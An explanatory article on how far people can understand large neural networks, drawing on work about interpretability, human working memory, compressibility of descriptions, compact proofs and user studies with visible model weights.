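# How far people can understand large learned models by reading, summarising and grouping their parts

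## What a learned model contains and what counts as understanding it

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Programmers write the code that lays out the series, but a training procedure sets most of the numbers in it, adjusting them over many examples until the outputs come close to the desired ones. The large language models behind chatbots are neural networks trained to continue text. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain, in terms a person can use, what a trained network computes.

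A person can inspect every part of a trained network and still not understand how it works. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the weights and elementary operations describe the network completely, and anyone who has them can compute any intermediate number. Yet Lillicrap and Kording know of nobody who can explain how such a network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to those weights and operations. They suspect this is because a network with broad abilities may not be compressible into a much shorter description that performs as well.

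### Weights, activations and features

The smallest working part of a network is a unit, or artificial neuron. Suppose that a unit reads the brightness of three pixels, and that training has given it the weights 0.5, −1 and 1.5 together with a constant of −1. On a picture where the three brightnesses are 2, 0 and 1, the unit multiplies each brightness by its weight and adds everything up:

(0.5 × 2) + (−1 × 0) + (1.5 × 1) − 1 = 1.5

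Many networks then replace any negative result with zero. The result here is 1.5, which is positive, so the unit passes it on unchanged. The four numbers that stay the same from picture to picture are the unit's parameters, and researchers often call all of them weights. The 1.5 is an activation, a number that exists only while the network processes this picture.

Even here, reading the weights one at a time can mislead. In this picture, raising the first pixel's brightness from 2 to 3 lifts the activation from 1.5 to 2, as we would expect from its weight of 0.5. But if the second pixel has a brightness of 2, the sum falls to −0.5 and the unit outputs zero. Raising the first pixel to 3 then brings the sum only to 0, so the output is still zero. The first pixel's effect depends on the second pixel's brightness, and this dependence is called an interaction. A large network contains an enormous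 number of interactions, stacked in layers.

Large language models have hundreds of billions of connections between units, according to Bowman's *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), and a model may use some of them many times on a single piece of text. Bowman concluded that any precise explanation of a model's behaviour would be too complex for a human to understand. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), a study of how explanations affect users of systems that answer questions about images, put the upper end of the range at trillions of parameters. The companies behind the best-known commercial models mostly do not publish exact counts.

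Single units are a poor basis for explaining a model. Each performs simple arithmetic, but as the philosopher Rabiza (2026) observes in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), looking at a unit in isolation does not show what it contributes to the behaviour of the whole. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations that tend to correspond to one recognisable property, such as an ear in a photograph of a face. They also look for circuits, the parts of a model that turn one set of features into another.

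One common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations of the first. Say that the unit above has two neighbours, whose activations on the same picture are 0 and 3, so that the three together read (1.5, 0, 3). The autoencoder holds a list of patterns that is longer than the number of units, perhaps five patterns for these three units, and one of them is (1, 0, 2). Multiplying that pattern by 1.5 gives back (1.5, 0, 3) exactly. A single entry, "pattern 1 at strength 1.5", has replaced three numbers. In a common version, training chooses the patterns so as to make the following quantity small:

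(squared difference between the original and the rewritten activations) + λ × (sum of the strengths of all patterns)

The first term favours accuracy, the second favours using few patterns at a time, and λ sets the balance between them. On a real model the match is never perfect. The output is a list of numbered patterns without names, so a person or another AI system still has to look at the inputs that activate each pattern and write a label for it.

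### Tests of understanding

Whether a list of well-labelled features amounts to understanding depends on what the word requires, and for a long time the field did not settle this. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers kept declaring models interpretable without saying what they meant. One way out is to define understanding by what a person can do once they have it. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, took this route: in their definition, a user understands a model if they can see which attributes cause its actions and can predict how a changed situation would lead to a different decision. A fuller list of abilities would be:

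- Predicting an output. The person sees a new input and says what the model will produce. Researchers call this forward simulation.
- Predicting a change. The person says whether and how the output will move if the input changes in a stated way.
- Noticing an error. The person can tell when a particular output is wrong, or when a question lies outside what the model can handle.
- Finding a fault. The person locates a defect in the model itself, including one that ordinary accuracy scores miss.
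- Altering the model as intended. The person changes some part of it and gets the effect they wanted, without others they did not want.

A person can pass some of these tests and fail others. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) recounts that in the 1690s somebody asked Isaac Newton which of three dice outcomes was the most probable. Newton calculated the right answer, but his verbal explanation of it would have given wrong answers on slight variants of the problem. Something similar happens in experiments with AI explanations. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, cites one in which a manipulation task revealed differences that forward simulation had not.

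Lipton's example of a fault is a model that estimated the risk of death from pneumonia. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. This was correct in the hospital's data, because patients with asthma received more aggressive treatment and died less often. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, those patients would have lost the treatment that lowered their risk. Measuring accuracy on the old records would not have revealed the problem, but a person who read the rule and knew some medicine could have noticed it.

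In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording judged that the methods then available for looking inside trained networks did not give practitioners enough understanding to improve performance, but that knowing the training code did.

A local explanation accounts for one output, while a global explanation accounts for how the model behaves in general. A correct local explanation can still suggest a false global one. For the unit with three pixels, the first pixel did add 1 to the sum in the first picture. But someone who concludes from this that brightening the first pixel always raises the output will be wrong whenever the second pixel is bright enough.

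An explanation can also sound right and still be false about the case it describes. *The Illusion of Competence* uses a distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg drew in 2020 between plausible explanations, which seem right to users, and faithful ones, which reflect what the model computes. Explanations that are plausible but not faithful are dangerous because users form a wrong picture of the system from them and then trust it. A reader's approval doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. Checking this requires comparing what the reader expects the model to do with what it does, and the check should include inputs that weren't used to write the explanation.

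### Simulatability and two kinds of size

The strictest standard in Lipton's paper, which he calls simulatability, is that a person can contemplate the entire model at once. This means a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks human capacity is so limited that disagreement over it can only span a few orders of magnitude. That range is small compared with the difference in size between a model that fits on a page and one with a trillion parameters. Later work often uses "simulatability" more loosely, for how well a person can predict a model's output on a new input from some description of the model, which need not be its parameters.

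He then notes that simulatability may come in two forms, one based on the model's total size and the other on the computation behind a single prediction. His example is a deep decision tree, which sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, with each answer determining the next question until the path ends in a verdict. A full tree with 20 levels of questions contains 1,048,575 of them, but any one case meets only 20. A person could work through those 20 by hand, but the whole tree is far too large for anyone to follow. Someone who has traced one case has a perfect explanation of that prediction (a local explanation) but almost no explanation of the whole tree (a global one), and cannot rule out a bad rule in some branch that no case has yet reached.

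In a standard neural network, every parameter takes part in every computation, so tracing a single output means going through the whole model. Some recent designs use only a fraction of the parameters for each word, but in the largest models that fraction is still billions of parameters.

Lipton concludes that no type of model is interpretable by nature. A linear model (a weighted sum of its inputs) with very many inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. This seems right. Replacing a network with a tree gains little transparency if the tree needs a million questions to do the same job.

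Lipton also describes a less demanding standard, decomposability, under which each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation, so nobody has to hold the whole model in mind. He warns against accepting this standard uncritically, even for linear models, whose weights look easy to read. For instance, the weight that connects vaccination with flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. An explanation of that weight that mentions only vaccination is therefore incomplete.

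### Why the feeling of understanding is a poor measure

Psychologists have good evidence that people overestimate their own understanding, so asking people whether they understand a model, though the easiest test, is likely to give answers that are too high. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure of the classic experiments by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. Participants first learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zipper or a can opener. Then they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of these, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, the ratings fell.

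Rozenblit and Keil named this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Its size, calculated later from two of their studies, was about half a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.49). It was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so a general tendency to boast cannot fully explain it. Other researchers have since found it in children and in experts. Training may not protect against it, since graduates in one study overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. Psychologists still disagree about the cause.

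Chromik and colleagues carried the procedure over to AI. Their participants played private lenders on a fictional platform, where a model predicted the risk that each borrower would default. The model was a random forest, in this case 100 decision trees that vote, and it used only seven attributes of each borrower. The explanations were Shapley values, a method from game theory that takes the difference between the average prediction and the prediction at hand and divides it among the attributes. For one applicant, having three or more dependents lowered the estimated risk by 7 percentage points from a base of 32%. Forty people took part under supervision and 107 online. They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several points:

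| Moment of rating | Supervised (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the model's outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their own test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The supervised group answered an average of 2.85 of the 8 test questions correctly and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. So the participants had learned something, though much less than their ratings implied. Taking the test did not significantly lower those ratings, and in the supervised group they rose slightly. The ratings fell only after participants saw the right answers, because until then they had not noticed that they were failing.

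These were mostly lay users with a few minutes' practice, so the numbers can't be assumed to apply to specialists who spend months on one network. But specialists may have similar trouble. Chromik and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kaur and others in which data scientists and machine-learning engineers took the charts of interpretability tools at face value and failed to use them to find problems in the data or the model.

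One of the causes that Rozenblit and Keil proposed applies directly to neural networks. Complex systems have parts within parts, and people who can name and describe the top-level parts tend to assume that they know how the system works. Shapley values encourage this assumption because they give each attribute a single number and hide the interactions between attributes. A diagram of labelled features could easily have the same effect. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes a related confusion, in which people mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. People who use a chatbot every day know a lot about operating it, so they could make the same mistake.

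Explanations that are easy to read do not solve this, and may make it worse. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) compared several ways of explaining a model, including showing its full architecture. Participants found the architecture hard to understand and not detailed enough, even though it contained all the information there was. With the explanations they found easiest, they understood what was stated but did badly on what was left unspecified. Conversely, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* reports a study in which explanations that showed the model's inner workings improved what people could do without significantly changing how well they felt they understood it.

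Shiffrin and colleagues argue that scientists fall for such illusions too, especially when they have a model that predicts well, because good prediction gives the impression of a good explanation. As an example of sounder practice, they cite aircraft manufacturers, who have long had the equations of fluid flow but still test wing designs in a wind tunnel before building them.

### Reading speed and working memory

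Simulatability depends on how fast people can take in a description and how much of it they can hold in mind at once. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with a total of 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute and fiction at 260.

At that speed, if each question in Lipton's tree takes ten words, a person can read the 20 questions behind one prediction in under a minute. Reading the whole tree takes about 730 hours, or roughly three months of eight-hour days. Reading a network with a hundred billion parameters, at one word per number, would take about 800 years without a pause. Reading time is only a lower bound, because the person would also have to do the multiplications.

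Working memory, the store in which people keep information while they use it, is the tighter limit. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* recounts that George Miller estimated its capacity at seven items, plus or minus two, and that Nelson Cowan later revised this to four, plus or minus one. Without rehearsal, the contents last about 15 to 20 seconds. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reports that the number of items recalled drops to about three when experimenters stop people from silently repeating the material. Researchers disagree about what causes these limits. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* explains that some hold that memory has a fixed number of slots, and others that it divides one limited resource among the items, so each gets less as their number grows. The measured capacity also varies with the task, so "about four" is a rule of thumb.

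These items are chunks, meaning groups that a person has learned to treat as one thing. In some of the experiments, a well-learned pair of words took up no more room in memory than a single word. Chunking is what makes it possible for experts to cope with complicated systems. It is also the main reason to name groups of parts in a network, since a good name lets a person hold a thousand activations in memory as one item.

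Chunking works less well when the parts interact. Halford and colleagues (2005) tested this in *How many variables can humans process?*, using graphs of statistical interactions. They chose problems in which people had to consider all the variables together and could not easily split the task into smaller ones. Thirty academics completed verbal descriptions to match the graphs (University of Queensland, 2005). Their accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and with five variables they did no better than chance. One comment on the four-way problems was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". A careful reader can understand the unit with three pixels, but a single unit in a large language model commonly combines thousands of inputs.

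## Estimating how short a faithful description can be

To understand a network, someone who can hold only about four interacting variables in mind needs a description far shorter than the network's list of weights. Lillicrap and Kording argue that broadly capable networks may have no such description, and they start from two board games.

### The argument from games

Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. The game is highly compressible because a description of unbeatable play is much shorter than a list of all the games.

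Go seems to be different. Lillicrap and Kording estimate that there are 10^1600 reasonably probable games, assuming about 800 moves with 100 options at each. Advice that eliminated half of these would barely help, since 5 × 10^1599 would remain. People have long tried to distil the game into instruction books, largely without success, and nobody knows how many rules unbeatable play would need. Lillicrap and Kording think the importance of the rules is heavy-tailed, meaning that the many minor rules left out of any short list of the most important ones still matter a great deal in total.

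How much a short list leaves out depends on how quickly importance falls. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that perfect play needs a million rules and that each adds its own fixed amount to performance. If the rule in rank r is 1/r as important as the first, the top 10 rules contribute 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 = 2.93. All million together contribute 14.39, so the top 10 capture 20% of performance. The table compares this with a faster and a slower decline:

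| Rules on the list | Importance falls as 1/r² | Importance falls as 1/r | Importance falls as 1/√r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 20% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 36% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 52% | 3.1% |

In the middle column, capturing 90% of performance takes about 237,000 rules, or about 330 hours of reading at 20 words a rule and 238 words a minute. In the left column, ten rules are nearly enough. Lillicrap and Kording do not measure this curve for Go or for any network, so the heavy tail is an assumption, though the record of the instruction books makes it plausible for Go.

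Lillicrap and Kording expect systems with broad abilities to be even less compressible than a network that only plays Go, because such systems need many facts about the world that can't be derived from general principles. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. People know similar things about roughly 30,000 categories of objects. A model that handles the world well has to contain most of this information, and so does any description that performs as well as the model.

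They also cite attempts to shrink networks. As of 2019, engineers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 parameters. A person could read that many numbers in about seven hours but would not understand the network any better.

### Temperature, pressure and partial descriptions

With a few variables, such as temperature and pressure, we can describe a gas briefly and predict its behaviour accurately without listing the state of every atom. Many neuroscientists hope for a similar middle level of description for the brain, and one could hope for the same for a neural network.

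Lillicrap and Kording reject the comparison with a gas for complicated tasks. The atoms in a gas are interchangeable and have a short memory, whereas each brain cell may be unique and have a memory that in effect goes back to birth. The comparison has the same problem for trained networks, because swapping the incoming weights of two units will usually change what a network does, while swapping two atoms leaves a gas's temperature unchanged. Lillicrap and Kording add that if nobody can describe a domain briefly, no brief description could work in it, however cleverly someone chose the variables.

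One reply is that a description can be useful without reproducing all of a model's performance, just as temperature is useful without giving the positions of the atoms. For example, Lipton cites a pneumonia model for which the single sentence "it rates patients with asthma as lower risk" would have been enough to stop a hospital from using it for triage. Lillicrap and Kording accept a version of this point, saying that a lossy model of how the brain computes eye movements might help to predict those movements. The reply works best when people know in advance what they want to find out. If they are worried about rare behaviour that nobody has thought of, a short description may well omit it.

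Another reply is that networks may contain reusable structure. A multiplication table for the numbers up to 1,000 has a million entries, but a child can learn a procedure that produces all of them. Research on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock (9 + 5 = 2), has found procedures of this kind in small networks. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Nanda and colleagues described one such network's algorithm in 2023 but did not explain how one type of layer carried out its part. The 2024 paper explains that layer as a form of numerical integration, which approximates an area by adding up many small pieces, and supports the explanation with a formal proof.

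This reply weakens the argument about skills more than the argument about facts, because a short procedure can replace a million sums but not a million unrelated facts about balloons and other objects. A large language model presumably contains both skills and facts.

### Whether no short description exists or nobody has found one

The modular addition case also shows that researchers can miss a short description for a while. Lillicrap and Kording concede that they have not proved impossibility and suggest looking for a proof. The natural tool for one is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A million repetitions of "01" have a very low Kolmogorov complexity because a one-line program can print them.

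Some objects have no description shorter than themselves. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so at least one of the eight cannot have a shorter string of its own. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) uses this counting argument to conclude that some decisions of an advanced AI will have no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible. But the argument shows only that incompressible objects exist, not which objects they are, and a trained network is far from a random string of digits.

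*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that, for any model, an explanation with clearly lower Kolmogorov complexity must disagree with the model on at least one input. This is close to true by definition, because an explanation that agreed everywhere would itself be a shorter program for the model. One disagreement among trillions of inputs would satisfy the theorem, and most users would not mind a disagreement that rare.

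Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in the complexity of the world, as Lillicrap and Kording did informally. They prove that four things cannot all hold: a complex environment, good performance, a short explanation and complete faithfulness. Leaving out small correction terms, and measuring everything in bits, their inequality is:

(AI's average surprise at the right output) + (average length of the explanation) ≥ (average complexity of the right output, given the input)

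The surprise is low when the AI gives the right output a high probability. The inequality holds because anyone with a completely faithful explanation can calculate the AI's probabilities, and then needs only as many extra bits as the AI's surprise to identify the right output. The explanation and the extra bits together form a program for that output, so they can't be shorter than the shortest such program.

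The result sets only a low minimum for the length of an explanation. A program can always contain an answer and print it, so an answer's complexity is never much greater than its length. For a chatbot that replies in 300 words, the inequality therefore never requires an explanation much longer than 300 words, and for a system that answers yes or no it requires almost no explanation. A version that covered thousands of answers at once would set a higher minimum, because one description would have to account for them all. Suzuki and Wang note that the complexity term is practically impossible to compute, and that they have not treated explanations that are only partly faithful. They recommend explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use.

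General theorems thus leave open how short a description of a particular network could be. Researchers can also study this question by trying to describe very small networks. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. One family of these networks finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC considers a network explained when someone can work out its accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without sampling its answers.

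The smallest network that ARC discusses has 10 parameters and compares two numbers. The researchers derived an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured one, by checking the signs and relative sizes of the network's weights. ARC measures the length of such an explanation by counting, in bits, the facts about the weights that the researchers had to check. This explanation took about 40 bits. ARC thinks that is plausibly no more than the selection that training had applied, so it regards the network as fully understood. The researchers went through the cases one by one, but the number of cases grows exponentially in deeper networks, and the explanation would soon be much longer than the weights.

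The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC has not yet managed to understand one with 432 parameters and an accuracy of 95.3%. The researchers found some structure in it, including units that keep track of the largest number so far. They extended that idea to build a somewhat larger network by hand, which reaches 99% accuracy. But they could not match most of the trained network's units to those of the handmade one, or derive the trained network's accuracy.

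This complicates Lillicrap and Kording's argument. "Find the second-largest number" is a very short description of the task, so this network is hard to describe because of the particular approximate solution that training found, not because the world is complicated. ARC reports only that it has not found an adequate short description of that solution, so one may still exist. Researchers have recovered exact programs for some other small networks, which a later section covers.

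### Measuring the trade-off with compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure the trade-off between brevity and faithfulness. They reason that someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it performs well without trying every input. Better understanding allows a shorter proof of the same guarantee.

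Researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%. A transformer's attention mechanism sets how much each input item contributes to the output. These networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so the number 12 gets almost 12 times as much attention as the number 10.

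A proof in this work is mainly a calculation that takes the weights and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Its length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations. Proofs range from running the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs, which is very long but gives the exact accuracy, to an empty proof, which guarantees nothing. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, most of which use their explanation of the network to skip some of the calculation. Wherever a strategy skips something, it has to assume that the unexplained part takes whatever values would reduce accuracy most.

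| Proof strategy | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers, in the worst order | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also assume the worst about numbers well below the largest | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Also use a cheap, crude bound on the attention calculation | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

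The last column shows how many numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions are correct. With no explanation, that is one score for each of 64 possible answers on each of the 16.8 million inputs.

The first shortcut makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next one makes the proof only 16 times shorter and lowers the guarantee by 25 points. Some of the strategies with shorter proofs guarantee almost nothing, although the networks are nearly always right.

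How much a shortcut lowers the guarantee depends partly on how faithful the explanation is. Several proof strategies rely on the approximation that attention scores depend only on the size of the number attended to. Across the 151 networks, proofs of the same type tended to give higher guarantees where this approximation was closer to the truth. Gross and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

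The biggest obstacle for Gross and colleagues was that small errors accumulate. Suppose a signal passes through 20 steps and a simplified description may be off by 10% at each. If every error makes the signal too large, the final result is 1.1²⁰ = 6.7 times too large. If half of them make it too large and half too small, the result is only about 10% too small. In real networks the errors often largely cancel, but a proof can't rely on this without a reason. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They speculate that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why the errors cancel. If so, a short description could be accurate in practice even though any proof of its accuracy would have to be long, so a weak guarantee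 is not good evidence that a description is bad.

Other researchers have since taken up the method. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses it to compare rival explanations of networks that learned operations from abstract algebra, and argues that the earlier explanations were incomplete. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a general test for causal explanations of a model's mechanism, since the tightness of the guarantee measures the explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof measures its simplicity.

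Researchers had to write the early proofs by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a recipe that avoids this by using a crosscoder for a model to produce a proof of how well the model performs. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses a single list of features to rewrite the activations of many layers at once. Part of the error in the proof comes from treating the features as if they acted separately, and the size of that part indicates how much they interact.

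The experiments used a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. At a typical unit, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total influence of all features. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each unit for each piece of text, a middle layer retained 10% of the performance that the full set of features had recovered. This figure rose to 63% when they trained another crosscoder with a penalty for interactions, so a single layer's work can be described much more briefly. For the whole model, the errors were still too large for the proof to guarantee anything. The model is also tiny compared with the ones behind commercial chatbots.

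### The cost of searching for a short description

Even when a short description exists, finding it may take too long. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines the search for a sufficient circuit, a set of units that reproduces a behaviour of the network when everything else is removed. The smallest such set is the shortest description of this kind. A network of only 100 units has about 10³⁰ possible sets, so trying them all is impractical.

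Adolfi and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this problem in general, unless a widely held assumption of computer science is wrong. They show that finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-hard, even for a single input. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a manageable time as the problem grows, and the assumption is that none exists. The task remains hard for shallower networks and for circuits that are only approximately the smallest, under all five definitions of "approximately" that they tried.

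Finding a circuit that works on all possible inputs belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be harder still. For one input, researchers can translate the search into a well-studied logic problem for which good practical software exists, but they cannot do this for all inputs at once. Global explanations are therefore harder to find than local ones, as well as longer.

Some easier searches are feasible. One is for the units that respond to a chosen concept and not to others. Another is for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour on one input and contains at least one unit whose removal would stop it from doing so, though many of its other units may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues think that popular automated methods, which remove one component at a time as long as the behaviour hardly changes, in effect perform this second kind of search. That would explain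 why the circuits these methods find are often larger than necessary and often fail on inputs outside the test set.

These are worst-case results for a simple type of network that also forms part of every transformer. They show that no fast method works on every network, but trained networks might have some regularity that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible, for example if networks contain many redundant circuits for the same behaviour, but they judge that the experimental evidence so far is against it.

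## How much of a model people can read

Nobody has a short description of any large language model, but anyone can download all the weights of some. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to People's Daily's *参数规模达2.8万亿，全球最大规模开源模型发布* (2026), it was then the largest open-source model in the world. In October the French company Mistral released the weights of a 1-trillion-parameter model, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

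At the average reading speed of 238 words a minute, counting each number as one word, Mistral's model would take about 8,000 years to read without a pause and Kimi K3 about 22,400 years. Actually reading them would take even longer, because a weight such as −0.0173 takes seven words to say. *City-Sized Minds* (2026) estimates that 200 billion parameters printed in 14-point type would cover 46 square miles, about the area of San Francisco.

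Ten thousand people reading for eight hours a day could read all of Kimi K3's weights in just under seven years. But each person would have read only one ten-thousandth of the weights, and nobody would know how those in one person's share interact with those in another's. A later section covers reading by AI systems, which could be much faster.

People have time to read all of a small enough model, and researchers have tested what they can do when they can see every number in it.

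### Predicting prices from a visible model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 people recruited online. Participants used a linear regression that estimated the price of New York apartments by adding up each apartment's attributes, each multiplied by a weight called a coefficient. One version used two attributes, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The other used eight, including the number of bedrooms, the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the coefficients, while others saw only the predictions. Both versions gave the same rounded prediction for all but one of the apartments, so differences in participants' behaviour came almost entirely from what they were shown.

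In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then went through twelve new ones. Except for a comparison group that had no model, they guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw two coefficients guessed the model's predictions most accurately, as the researchers had expected. People who saw eight guessed least accurately, even compared with people who saw none. The researchers compared these last two groups only after seeing the data, but the result was the same in their second experiment. One possible cause is that the larger model had a negative coefficient for the total number of rooms, which corrected for overlap with other attributes but, like the weight for vaccination in Lipton's example, makes little sense by itself.

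Being able to predict the simple model's output did not improve people's decisions. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better by copying it. But participants who saw its two coefficients followed it no more closely than others followed the eight-attribute model with its coefficients hidden.

The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's prediction, making it much too high. People who saw the coefficients corrected this error less than people who did not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

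In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices themselves before they heard about the model, and visible coefficients no longer made them worse at correcting the error. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had two explanations for the change. In the earlier experiments, the numbers on the screen may have distracted people from the odd layout, or people who had just guessed the model's high prediction may have stayed close to their guess.

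The fourth experiment tested the explanation about attention. The researchers showed 800 people only the two-attribute model and no longer asked them to guess its prediction. Half of the participants saw a red warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients again corrected the model's error less than people who did not, so guessing the prediction can't have been the only cause. With the warning, the two groups did not differ significantly.

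This fits Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' view that the coefficients caused information overload, but does not prove it. A warning would help people who had overlooked the apartment's layout for any reason, and some may have checked the apartment less carefully because they saw a formula and trusted it.

The two coefficients made lay users worse at noticing an error, but helped the researchers, who were specialists looking for one, predict where it would occur. The researchers could see that the model put too high a price on a bathroom, so they came up with the apartment with three bathrooms.

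### Length, new concepts and arithmetic

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured which kinds of complexity slow readers down. They wrote sets of rules for recommending meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. A rule might be that if it is raining and the alien is grumpy, the meal should contain dairy or vegetables. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, check a given one, and say whether changing one fact would affect whether a recommendation was right.

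The sets had between two and ten lines, and some defined new concepts that later lines used. The table shows how much each change added to the average time for a correct answer, in seconds:

| Change to the rules | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more term in each line's output | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Spelling concepts out instead of naming them | −7.9 | −13.0 |
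| One more repetition of each condition | +0.9 | +1.9 |

Each new concept slowed readers about as much as five or six extra lines. The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from chance, and the effect of length was statistically significant in only one of the two domains. None of these changes clearly affected accuracy, probably because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed. Answering the question about changing a fact took 9 to 21 seconds longer than predicting a recommendation, and participants got it wrong more often. The researchers recruited 900 people but analysed results from only 367, mainly because many of the others had failed the practice questions, so these figures describe fairly able readers.

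Naming a concept slowed people down, which is surprising because a name should let a reader treat several conditions as one chunk in working memory. An earlier version of the study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), also found that people seemed to prefer one complicated line to several simple ones. An example from that version may explain these results. Its rules defined "windy" as "checking the news or coughing", so the word's ordinary meaning was no help and readers had to look up the definition. Lage and colleagues cite a study by Schmid and others in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster at simulating a program. A name probably saves effort only when the reader already knows or can guess what it stands for.

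Arithmetic is harder for people than following rules. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out the output of three small models, and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried. The models were a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum that a formula turns into a probability) and a neural network. A screenshot of the network with two inputs shows 18 multiplications and seven constants to add, so it had only 25 parameters. On-screen forms guided participants through each calculation. Participants then saw the same input with one number changed, and had to give the new output without space to redo the calculation. Every answer was yes or no, so guessing would be right half the time.

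| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

For the neural network, participants' answers on the changed input were not significantly better than guessing. A person can read 25 numbers in about six seconds, but some participants spent more than half an hour working through a network.

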